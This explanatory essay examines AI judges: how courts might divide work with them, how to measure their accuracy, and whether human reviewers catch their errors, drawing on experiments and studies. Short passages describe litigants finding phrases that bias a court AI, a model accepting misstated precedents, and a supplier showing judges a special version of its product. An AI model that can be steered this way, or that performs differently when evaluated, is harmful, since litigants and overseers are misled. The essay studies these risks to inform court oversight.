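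Reviewing every draft also lets the court keep track of errors. Suppose landlords' lawyers discover a phrase that makes the AI favor their side, and the share of rulings a judge would change rises from 2% to 6%. Judges who read every draft would probably notice within weeks. After the AI's promotion, 600 people a year could get the wrong result without anyone tracking the errors. Volokh takes this danger seriously because one program may decide most of a court's cases, so a litigant could gain far more from a flaw in it than from one judge's known prejudice. He admits that a human supervisor might spot some of the problems, but the promotion he proposes would remove that supervisor.

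Auditing a random sample of cases would show roughly how many rulings are doubtful, with a small part of the work. Rereading 500 cases would take 250 hours and find about 10 doubtful rulings at the old rate or 30 at the new one, though most of the wrong rulings would still stand.

The analogy with the law firm is weak in two other ways. First, a low revision rate could mean that the AI's drafts are excellent or that the judges are not reading them. Volokh's blind comparison avoids this problem, so it should carry more weight. Second, a new partner is the same person the firm has watched for years, whereas developers release new AI models every few months. Volokh suggests replacing AI judges about every three years and repeating the comparison on the new versions. If a court let its supplier update the model in between, it would be relying on a version it had not evaluated.

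### Separate tasks or shared ones

Volokh treats the stage in which the AI drafts and the judge reviews as a safe apprenticeship, but some legal scholars think it is the most dangerous arrangement. The judge may defer too readily to the machine's draft, which is known as automation bias, while others worry less about the machine because a human is supposed to be watching it. The pair may then fail to combine the strengths of both, as people assume it will. A court may buy a drafting tool that it would never trust to decide alone, and then let it decide in practice. Openly delegating decisions to a machine would at least require a law authorizing it, and the machine would probably have to meet a stricter standard of accuracy. Crootof is also wary of human–machine teams, though she warns that people may trust the machine too little as well as too much.

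The proposed remedy is to divide the judge's job into tasks and assign each one entirely to a human or entirely to a machine. Machines would get well-defined tasks that don't require a judge's training, such as transcribing hearings, organizing files and removing names from judgments before publication. For some tasks, most clearly drafting a ruling, nobody can separate the human's contribution from the machine's. The court should choose openly between the human and the machine for these tasks, even if that means excluding AI.

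The advice suits the beginning and end of a case better than the middle. Whoever summarizes a 300-page file chooses what the judge will not see, even though the task looks well defined. The tracks that state courts use have the same weakness, because the person who sorts the cases needs no legal training and still affects who wins. The important question is whether a mistake can change the result without anyone noticing. An error in a transcript can change the result, but the people who were in the room can correct it. Only someone who has read the file can correct an omission from a summary.

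A milder proposal would let courts keep sharing decisions between humans and machines if they first published a written justification, with evidence that the human reviewers catch mistakes, and submitted it for public approval. A determined court could still write a strained justification, but it would have to provide evidence that courts now rarely have to show.

### Judges make the rules, machines apply them

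Of all the divisions, this one seems to leave the most authority with humans, since the machine only applies rules that judges have made. But applying a rule often makes law too, and Volokh notes that the boundary between the two is not sharp. Each time a court decides whether the police had "probable cause" for a search, it helps define the phrase.

American courts try to separate applying rules from making them. Many mark opinions that merely apply settled law as "unpublished", and these do not bind later courts. However, judges do this after they have studied the case. A court that automated the application of rules would have to sort cases beforehand, and if an AI did the sorting, it would control which questions reached the judges who make the rules.

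Coan and Surden (2024) argue in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* that AI moves the moral and political choices in judging to other stages, such as the choice of model and the wording of the question, rather than removing them. It often hides these choices too. They call this the "law of conservation of judgment". As an example, they use the Third Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, which forbids housing soldiers in a private home in peacetime without the owner's consent. They asked two chatbots whether it also stops a state governor from moving in. ChatGPT answered no, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude answered yes, because the amendment's purpose is to protect homes from government intrusion. A court that chose one of these products over the other would also be choosing a theory of interpretation, possibly without knowing it.

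Coan and Surden then had both chatbots decide two recent Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on affirmative action in college admissions. When given no instructions about method, both followed the existing precedents and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. When told to follow the Constitution's original meaning, both overruled those precedents. Both changed their answers when the researchers replied with standard counterarguments.

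Those models were from 2024, and a current one may change its answers less under argument. But even a perfectly consistent model needs someone to choose its method, and that choice could settle thousands of cases at once. An official who edits one line of the model's instructions could influence the law more than most judges do, without holding a hearing or publishing an opinion.

This division is also the most exposed to what Crootof calls lock-in, the added permanence of rules written into software. Courts that follow precedent already change slowly, and she argues that they would lose legitimacy if their law stagnated. Re and Solow-Niederman point to one way that could happen. An AI may stay the same, while a human bench changes even if nobody plans it, because judges age, live through the same events as everyone else and eventually retire.

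Volokh replies that people can replace an AI judge whenever they like, and that frequent replacement might keep up with public values better than judges who hold on to the values of their youth. He is right that software need not be permanent. Today's models take instructions in plain English, so a court could change a rule in an afternoon. But whoever controls the instructions would have to make that change deliberately, and it would apply everywhere at once. Human judges develop law more gradually. One tries a new reading of a rule, others adopt or reject it, and a higher court can compare the results. If a single machine applies every rule, this experimentation stops. A court could preserve some of it by sending a random share of ordinary cases to human judges, who would then apply the rules as well as read them.

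### One eviction, divided three ways

Suppose a landlord sues to evict a tenant, saying she owes $3,000 in rent for May and June. She answers that she paid May's $1,500 in cash to the building manager. She withheld June's rent because she had almost no hot water for three weeks. Assume local law excuses rent during a "serious defect", and a landlord who demands more than the tenant owes loses the case. The tenant therefore stays if either claim succeeds.

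In the shared arrangement, an AI drafts the ruling and a judge must approve it. Here the AI drafts an order for the tenant to leave, on the grounds that she has no receipt and the loss of hot water was not serious. The file also contains a text message in which the manager thanks her for the cash. A judge who reads the file can reject the draft, because she has full power over both the facts and the law. But if she has 40 cases that morning and signs without reading, the AI and whoever wrote its instructions have decided the case.

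The work can also be divided by task, with the machine finding the facts and the judge applying the law. The machine finds that the tenant did not pay May's rent and that the hot water was off for 20 of 21 days. The judge may not reopen either finding, so she cannot decide the dispute about the cash, even if she has seen the text message and believes the tenant. She can still decide whether 20 days without hot water is a serious defect, because that is a question about what the law requires. If she thinks it is, the tenant stays. The machine's wording has some influence on this decision too. If it had described the hot water as "intermittent", she might have decided against the tenant. And if the parties had argued only about the cash, as they might in many rent cases, she would have had nothing to decide.

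In the last version, judges make the rules and the machine does everything else. An appeals court has held that a loss of hot water becomes a serious defect after 14 days in a row. The machine again finds the cash payment unproven. Because the boiler worked on the eleventh day, the tenant went without hot water for two stretches of ten days but never for 14, so she must leave. The appeals judges, who set the rule months earlier without knowing about her boiler, controlled the finding on hot water, along with whoever decided how literally the machine should read the rule. The tenant has no judge at the hearing to persuade that one day of hot water makes no difference. A judge might have agreed, and her ruling might have improved the rule for the next tenant.

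All three versions assume that the tenant answers the lawsuit. If she doesn't, her case will probably end in a default, as most evictions ordered in Los Angeles do, and whoever checks the landlord's papers will control the outcome. Software like the Los Angeles prototype might detect an error in his forms, but it could not detect the cash payment because his papers don't mention it.

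## How accurately do AI systems decide cases, and how can anyone tell?

The dispute over May's rent has a right answer, because the tenant either gave the manager $1,500 or didn't. But two careful judges could disagree about whether 20 days without hot water is a serious defect, and no later discovery would prove either wrong, so that dispute may not have a right answer. Even when a case depends only on facts, the court seldom learns afterward what happened. Anyone who says that an AI decides 95% of cases correctly therefore has to explain what counted as correct.

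*Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday 2025) begins with the radar system that calls balls and strikes in baseball's top minor league. Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong, and this is a rare case in which nearly everyone, including people who dislike the machine, agrees that it is more accurate. But the rule book's strike zone differs from the one umpires usually apply. Under the rule book, the zone is three-dimensional, and a pitch that only clips the bottom of its front or the top of its back is a strike. Umpires usually call that pitch a ball, as players and fans expect. Someone has to choose between the written zone and the customary one before anyone can count mistakes.

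No instrument can measure whether a court decision is correct, so researchers need a substitute for the right answer. They can compare an AI system's decisions with the rulings of human judges, the results of appeals, or the opinions of experts who don't know which decisions came from a machine. They can also test the system on invented cases written to have a known answer.

### Agreement with human judges

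In June 2024 Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues before the U.S. Supreme Court, gave Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, the briefs in all 37 cases that the Court had decided on the merits so far that term. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (2024) quotes his results. Claude reached the Court's outcome in 27 cases, or 73%. Unikowsky thought its answers in the other ten were reasonable, and often found them more persuasive than the Court's. He concluded that Claude was "fully capable of acting as a Supreme Court Justice right now". (At a later argument Justice Samuel Alito asked him whether the Court should let Claude decide the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *do you think we should ask Claude to decide this case?* records that he said no.)

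Claude's 73% rate of agreement with the Supreme Court is hard to interpret. The Court usually reverses the rulings it agrees to review, so a program that always answered "reverse" would also match it in well over half of its cases. The ten mismatches are errors only if the justices were right. Unikowsky judged whether they were by reading the arguments himself, and he knew which ones were Claude's.

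A model can match judges' decisions more often without deciding cases better. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a model on fifteen years of Supreme Court data so that it learned the sitting justices' personalities, preferences and legal commitments. The model correctly forecast 82% of the cases in the Court's 2024 term. Such a model is useful to a lawyer deciding whether to settle. But it learns a justice's prejudices along with her legal reasoning, and it would repeat both if a court let it decide cases.

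Human work used to grade an AI system can also be incomplete. In a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer attached a 43-page survey of federal officials who could be removed only for good cause. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, gave the same task to STARA, a Stanford system that searches statutes. In less than an hour, it found 93% of the officials on Breyer's list and at least eight more who plausibly belonged there. A grader who treated Breyer's list as complete would have marked those additions as mistakes. One of them was the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection from removal the Supreme Court struck down about a decade later.

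Appeal decisions seem to be a better standard for measuring accuracy, because a higher court has looked for errors. But the reversal rate alone reveals little, since losers appeal only some rulings and appeal courts often defer to trial judges, leaving many doubtful findings in place. Hasday suggests comparing how often an AI and the trial judges each match the appeal court's decisions. Suppose appeal judges uphold 850 of 1,000 rulings. The trial judges score 85%, and an AI that reached the appeal court's result in 900 of the same cases would have a claim to be more accurate. Deference favors the trial judges in this comparison. When the appeal court upholds a doubtful finding, the trial judge is counted as right and an AI that found otherwise is counted as wrong, so a higher score for the AI would be impressive.

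A few decisions have measurable consequences. New York judges are supposed to set bail according to the risk that a defendant will not return to court. In a study by Kleinberg and colleagues, a statistical model predicted that risk better than the judges did, and using it could have cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Hasday doubts that judging decisions by later outcomes would work well for other kinds of cases, and finds it difficult even for bail. In a contract dispute, for example, no later event shows whether the ruling was correct.

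Hasday's remaining option is to judge the procedure instead of the results. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority of judges is right more often than one judge, provided that each is right more than half the time and that they err independently. If three such judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. An AI that reliably reproduced the majority view of qualified judges would therefore be more accurate than one of them sitting alone. But experiments have cast some doubt on whether judges are right more than half the time.

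### Asking experts who don't know which is which

Volokh would require an AI to pass a blind comparison before it was promoted to judge. He calls it the Modified John Henry Test, after the railroad worker in the folk song who raced a steam drill. Ten average performers and a computer might each carry out ten tasks, and ten experts would grade the results without knowing who produced them. The computer passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It doesn't have to beat the best, because courts can't fill every seat with top performers. The average depends on the job, so an AI considered for the Supreme Court would be compared with experienced appeal judges.

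Ho and Martin describe a blinded study that comes close to this. Contract law professors compared answers to common hypothetical questions from AI models and other professors, and preferred the AI answers about 75% of the time. They rated 3.5% of the AI answers harmful, compared with nearly 40% of one professor's. On that evidence, the models would pass Volokh's test for explaining contract law. Deciding a disputed case is harder because the facts in a hypothetical question are already settled.

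Volokh's graders judge how persuasive an opinion is. He argues that experts who are persuaded by an opinion have concluded that its result is correct, and he expects this link between persuasive writing and sound judging to be his most controversial claim. His argument is strong on pure questions of law, where there is often no standard beyond what well-informed people think after hearing the arguments. The test can fail badly on questions of fact. An order evicting the tenant would read smoothly if it left out the manager's text message thanking her for the cash, and a grader who saw only the order wouldn't know the message existed. Volokh accepts that fact-finding needs a different test. Graders could read the whole file, but grading a case would then take about as long as deciding it.

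His design for the judge also has a problem. The program would write the most persuasive argument it could for each possible result, then choose the most persuasive one. As such a program improves, it also gets better at defending the wrong result, and it may end up choosing between two polished opinions by how well they are written.

### A war-crimes appeal with the answer built in

Researchers who write the case themselves can change one detail at a time and see whether the ruling changes. Spamann and Klöhn (2016) did this with 31 U.S. federal judges in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. The judges had up to an hour to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding atrocities against civilians by supplying the army that committed them. The main question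 on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes.

Half of the judges received an earlier decision that required no such proof, which pointed toward upholding the conviction. The other half received one that did require it, which pointed toward reversal. The researchers also varied the defendant. He was either a remorseful Croat who worked for reconciliation after the war or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. His character was not supposed to affect whether he was guilty.

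The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the defendant's character had a large one. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The researchers also gave the same case to 91 students at elite law schools, and *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports that the students responded to the precedent but not to the defendant's character.

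In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) then ran the experiment on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, with 25 runs of each version of the case. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. The percentages are rounded and calculated from the differences between groups that the paper reports.

| Defendant | Precedent favors | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 40% | 91% |
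| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges and GPT-4o differed most clearly in the top row, where the law favored conviction and the defendant was likable. Most of the judges let him off, but GPT-4o never did. Overall, the model's rulings changed with the precedent but not significantly with the defendant, so Posner and Saran describe it as a formalist, a judge who follows legal rules and ignores everything else.

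The lower rows fit that description less well. When the precedent pointed toward reversal, GPT-4o still upheld the conviction in 38 of 50 runs. Posner and Saran suspect a bias toward upholding, which the model may have learned because most real appeals fail. Overall, GPT-4o followed the precedent in 61% of its runs, compared with about 42% for the judges. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so a judge could lawfully reject it. GPT-4o also worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the full texts were too long for it.

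Thirty-one judges is a small sample, only about eight per row. But *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) later tested 299 judges from seven countries in a similar experiment and again found no effect of precedent.

The written reasons were a poor guide to what had influenced the decisions. None of the judges mentioned the defendant's character, although it had influenced them. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, who also weighs moral and practical consequences, it still upheld the conviction but gave different reasons. An expert grading the opinions blind could have read them all without discovering either fact.

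### A car accident, and newer models

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car-accident case, which American judges are more likely to hear than a war-crimes appeal. A woman was badly hurt in a car that her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

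Some of them decided the case as if they sat in Wyoming, which has a fixed rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. The others decided it as if they sat in South Dakota, which has a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took that to be the state where both friends lived. They swapped the locations of the accident and the homes between Kansas and Nebraska so that either state's law could be the correct one. They also varied which friend deserved more sympathy, and this time it made no difference.

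In Posner and Saran (2026), *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 decided the case 200 times and applied the correct law every time. The judges applied it 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%. GPT-4o scored 90%, far better than its record on the war-crimes appeal would suggest. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout each scored 50%.

GPT-4.1 followed South Dakota's standard in every run and Wyoming's rule in none, apparently because it always chose the law of the state where the friends lived. A court that looked only at the average would have thought the model mediocre and missed that it got every case of this type right for South Dakota and wrong for Wyoming.

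Better models can also be swayed by irrelevant details. Posner and Saran reran the war-crimes appeal on newer models, each at two randomness settings. Most still decided more like the students than like the judges. But Llama 4 Scout and, at one setting, GPT-4.1 favored the sympathetic defendant, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder on him at one setting. Gemini 3 Pro showed no such effect. The summaries that GPT-4o read may have left out some of the subtler details about the defendant. If so, its result is weaker evidence that such details don't affect its decisions.

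The perfect scores on the car accident case come from eight versions of one dispute, with the facts already established and both sides' arguments clearly set out. They are good evidence that recent models can apply a stated rule to settled facts, but they don't measure how well a model would decide a disputed fact, such as whether the tenant paid her rent.

### Is the judge who follows the law more closely the better judge?

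The judges' departures from the law in the accident case followed a pattern. The law called for the Kansas cap in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in 31%. Many seem to have disliked leaving a disfigured woman with a third of what she had lost. They departed from the law more under South Dakota's flexible standard than under Wyoming's fixed rule, as one would expect if they were using that flexibility to reach a fair result.

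Some of those departures may not have been errors. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one correct answer. They quote a judge who chose Kansas law on the respectable ground that the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken place there. If the standard permits that argument, the judges did better than 52%, and part of GPT-5's lead comes from how the researchers defined the right answer. If the judges' accuracy really were 52%, using a panel would help little, because under the Condorcet theorem a panel of three would be right only 53% of the time.

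Legal realists defend judges who bend the law. They argue that rules produce absurd results in cases that nobody foresaw, and that a judge who softens them may keep the public's confidence in the courts. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran make a related argument that GPT-4o is a worse judge than professionals, since it decided like a law student and hardly anyone thinks that students make better judges than professionals do.

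Experience surely improves judges in ways the experiment did not test, such as handling a witness or spotting a bad settlement, but that does not mean every difference between judges and students reflects wisdom. It is hard to see the wisdom in freeing a polite officer and convicting a rude one on the same evidence. The damages cap is a better example for the realists, because the Kansas Supreme Court struck it down in 2019, after the experiment, and 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind.

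Those courts, however, acted openly, and their decisions applied to everyone. A judge who avoids the cap by picking the wrong state's law helps one plaintiff and seldom says why. The defendant, who would have to pay roughly half of the $750,000 himself, can't respond to reasons the judge hasn't given. For routine claims under clear rules, a decision-maker that applies the law as written is probably an improvement. Where the law calls for discretion, a test that allows only one right answer can't identify the better judge. Posner and Saran draw a similar distinction and would let AI decide low-stakes disputes under mechanical rules, subject to human review.

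### Ninety-nine disputes and a software update

A court that adopts a model after testing it will eventually receive a new version. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports the effect of one such change. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer complaints to Kleros, an online service that resolves disputes with randomly selected panels of crowdsourced jurors. Kleros founder Federico Ast and two colleagues gave AI models 99 of these disputes and the rules that the human jurors had followed.

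Results varied considerably by model. Of the 99 cases, ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' record. The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, reached the same outcome as Opus 4.7 in 88 of the cases. Ten of the 11 outcomes that changed moved from the customer to the company, and the company's share of wins rose from 86% to 95%. If the changes were random, a split at least as lopsided as ten to one would occur only about once in 85 tries.

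The cause appears to be a stricter view of the burden of proof. One customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and pointed out that Lemon had produced no evidence that the customer had authorized it. The older version treated this as strong evidence of fraud and ruled for the customer. The newer version also found Lemon's defense weak, but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim and had not done so.

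This study has no answer key, so it can't show which version was more accurate. The newer version was more consistent, but a customer can hardly produce login records that only the exchange holds. A legislature or an appeal court could reasonably choose either rule. A software company effectively changed the rule, probably without intending to, and two customers with identical complaints could get opposite results because one complained a week later.

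At the same rates, a model update would change about 1,100 outcomes in the imaginary small-claims court with 10,000 cases a year, and around 1,000 of them would change against consumers. A company that knew this could specify the newer version in its contracts. Ast and his colleagues suggest recording the model and version in every case, as arbitrators' names are recorded now, and letting parties object to a model with a known leaning. They have an interest in the matter because Kleros supplies human jurors, but they have published their data.

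Using the same version of a model does not guarantee equal treatment either. When Posner and Saran later repeated their 100 runs of the war-crimes appeal with the same model and settings, 24 of the outcomes changed. They also cite tests by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some models of that generation answered up to half of a set of legal questions inconsistently, even with the randomness setting at zero. GPT-5's unbroken record on the car accident suggests that newer models are steadier, at least when the answer is clear. Human judges also disagree with one another, so the fair comparison is with how much outcomes in an ordinary courthouse depend on which judge is assigned, not with perfect consistency.

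### Letting courts do the testing

A court could have caught the change between the two versions of Claude by running 99 old files through the new version before adopting it. Few courts have a system for running such a test. In a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges that Ho and Martin cite, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work and about 20% formally banned AI in their chambers. Judges who want to experiment with the leading models mostly have to use personal accounts under consumer terms.

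Ho and Martin propose a secure website, run by the judiciary, where judges and their staff could put the same question to several companies' models. They could inspect each model's sources and intermediate steps and compare its answer with conventional research and known outcomes. The system would record the model and version used, and the companies would have to announce significant changes. At first it would use only public records. Stanford University runs a similar service for nearly 40,000 people. That service uses one or two full-time engineers and some part-time and contract help, and its models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month.

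The contracts would also have to prevent suppliers from giving judges a special version of their products. Uber once identified regulators and showed them a version of its app with cars that did not exist. An AI company with a lawsuit pending has a similar reason to show judges its product at its best, and tests of that version would reveal little about the one litigants use.

In July 2025 Unikowsky had Claude Opus 4 answer the questions that the justices had put to him in a real Supreme Court argument, and said that a robot lawyer would be an above-average advocate before the Court. Ho and Martin repeated the exercise with a newer model and a lower-court case about TikTok. One of the model's first answers contained arguments that the government's lawyer had made only after a judge pressed him. But when a question misstated what an earlier case had held, the model did not correct the error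 and based its answer on it. An AI adjudicator with the same weakness would favor whichever side misstated precedents most confidently.

In another trial, Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 whether a federal agency had properly answered objections to its repeal of a set of environmental regulations. The file contained 88,800 public comments. The model produced a useful memo with citations in 18 minutes, but it had looked at only the top ten results of each search. A judge could not have learned this from the memo. Ho and Martin found out by examining the record of the model's steps, so a court should insist on seeing that record.

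False holdings, where a lawyer cites a case for something it does not say, make good test material because everyone can agree on the right response. A court could plant them in old briefs, and add invented disputes like the car accident and closed cases whose facts later came out. It would have to keep the collection secret, since a published test may end up in the next model's training data, which would let the model answer from memory. It would also need to score judges working with the AI as well as the AI alone, because the pair may do better or worse than either would alone. Finally, it would need to check random samples of live decisions for errors that no one thought to plant.

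## Does a judge who checks an AI's recommendation catch its mistakes?

A judge who checks an AI's drafts can mistakenly approve a bad draft or make a good one worse. Rules that require human review mostly guard against the first mistake. The second can do as much harm, because most drafts are good and the judge therefore has more chances to make it.

As with appeals, checking can do more harm than good when few of the first decisions are wrong. It reduces errors only if

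c × e > s × (1 − e)

where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of wrong drafts that the judges catch, and s is the share of right drafts that they spoil. With an AI that errs in 2% of cases, judges who catch 60% of its mistakes can afford to spoil only about 1.2% of the good drafts.

To measure c and s, researchers have to know which recommendations were wrong. In some routine cases, they can find this out from the case file.

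### Law students check debt cases with and without an AI

The superior court in Los Angeles receives as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt-collection cases. Only 6% of the people sued for debts there respond, so the court's own check is usually the only one. Its staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, with more than a dozen legal requirements to verify and a file that averages about 55 pages.

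*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports an audit of 188 default judgments that the court had granted to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. The audit found that 4% of the cases had a defect that should have prevented any judgment, such as a lawsuit filed too late. In 10% the debt buyer should have received less money, and in 32% it should have had to correct its papers before getting a judgment.

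With the court's help, they then built a tool on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. For each requirement, the tool pulls quotations from the file, confirms that they appear there, and then writes a recommendation. The reviewer sees "satisfied" or "not satisfied", a short explanation, and links to the highlighted passages.

The researchers tested the tool on 66 law students, who first had 80 minutes of training. Half of the experiment took place in a room where students saw the AI's findings, and the other half in a room where they had the same checklist and files but no AI. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and the website marked anything unfinished as satisfied. The comparison covers 204 case evaluations in each group. The correct answer for each requirement was the majority view of three law students who had separately reviewed the file beforehand. The table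 shows how often each group's evaluations matched the correct answers.

| Requirement | Student alone | AI alone | Student with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and filing deadline | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
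| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Sum requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

With the AI's help, average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. Students also spent 12.8 seconds (26%) less on each requirement. Their confidence rose by 2.2 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be chance. That is reassuring, because a tool that made reviewers badly overconfident would be dangerous.

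The students usually noticed when the AI was wrong, but they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that the unassisted group got right. These losses were smaller than the gains from following good advice. The AI alone averaged about 93%. Students using it averaged only about one point higher, and the experiment was too small to show that this difference was more than luck.

The average improved mostly because, in terms of the formula, the tool reduced the spoiling of good cases. In cases without a defect serious enough to defeat the claim, wrongful rejections fell from roughly 35 to 17. Only 11 of the 204 evaluations involved such a defect, and students without the AI rejected eight of those while students with it rejected nine. The tool also helped students catch plaintiffs who asked for more than their complaint allowed. Students with it caught 17 of 18, compared with 11 of 18 without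 it. But both groups missed half of the six broken chains of ownership, which take more reasoning to find.

The court's staff might gain more or less than the students did, because they are more experienced but have four minutes instead of ten and no standard checklist. After six months with a tool that is right more than nine times in ten, a reviewer might also stop opening the links. Worledge and colleagues plan to work with the court on a year-long study that could test this.

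### A risk score shown at random

Debt cases suit this kind of test because a reviewer can look up the date of the last payment. A judge who sets bail has to predict what the defendant will do, and nothing in the file can confirm the prediction.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran the first randomized field trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions. The score uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A formula then recommends either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. The judge saw the score and the recommendation in about half of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random.

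*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge's decision matched the AI's recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation therefore led the judge to agree with it in about one more case out of every 18.

It is hard to tell whether those changes made the decisions better, because nobody can observe what a defendant held on cash bail would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes it as the core problem the trial's analysts had to solve. They could work around it because the lottery made the two groups alike, so each should contain about the same proportion of people who would have behaved well if released. If judges with the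 score released more of these people, they must have demanded cash unnecessarily from fewer.

The study found no significant difference in any kind of error between the judge's decisions with and without the score. It also estimated that following the recommendation every time would have produced worse results than the judge's decisions, with or without the score. The recommendation called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the unaided judge, and many of those defendants would have stayed out of trouble without it. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was also too harsh.

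The judge resisted a tool that was often too severe, but seeing its recommendations did not detectably help the judge decide which ones to reject. The data are preliminary, and the analysis uses them to illustrate its method. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. It did find hints that the score made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men rated as risky, differences that an overall average could hide.

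### Which judges improve on the algorithm?

The Dane County trial compares decisions with and without a score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied only judges who had a score and asked whether overriding the algorithm's recommendation helped. Their data cover 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

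The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because lenient judges release more people and so see more of them miss court or get arrested again. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 16 of those released miss court or are arrested again. If the algorithm had released the 80 it considered safest, that number might have been 14, which would mean the judge's overrides led to two more failures.

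The figure of 14 is hard to determine because the judge will have jailed some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would release. The researchers could estimate it because the court assigned cases according to who was on shift, which was almost random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and others were stricter. The researchers tracked how the misconduct rate changed from the strict judges to the lenient ones, then projected what it would be if every defendant below a given score went free.

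On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm, so a judge working with an algorithm can do better than the algorithm alone.

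The skilled judges differed from the others in their use of facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also relied too much on an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to jail the next low-risk defendants, who had no connection to that case. The skilled judges did not override the algorithm more often than the others, and they had similar politics and years on the bench, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

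Most of these judges did worse than an algorithm, while the judge in Dane County did better than one, perhaps partly because the two studies measured different things. The Dane County recommendation did worse largely because it called for cash bail too often. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate equal, so they compared only how well judges and the algorithm told risky defendants from safe ones. A score can rank defendants well even when the recommendation based on it sets the threshold in the wrong place. Correcting the threshold is a job for whoever sets the policy, and asking judges to correct for it one defendant at a time is a poor substitute.

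A court that used this method could learn which judges' overrides help, then train the other judges or limit their discretion. But it would need many cases per judge and an outcome it could observe later, and few kinds of case besides bail provide both.

### Too much trust or too little

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. A reviewer makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the software gave no warning, as when a clerk misses an expired deadline that it did not flag. She makes an error of commission when she follows the software against the evidence in front of her, as a judge does if she signs the order to evict the tenant despite the manager's thank-you message in the file.

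Experiments in medicine and aviation have documented automation bias for decades. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 study in which prescribing errors rose by 57% when software wrongly warned that a drug was unsuitable. The paper also describes RisCanvi, a tool that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. This suggests blind trust but doesn't prove it, because an official might reasonably consider a risk of nearly one in five to be high.

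American judges have tended toward the opposite fault, often overriding the risk scores they are given. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole, found that the scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions and found no sign that judges use them as a shortcut. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing score declined over time. In a 2019 laboratory experiment, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's prediction. A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

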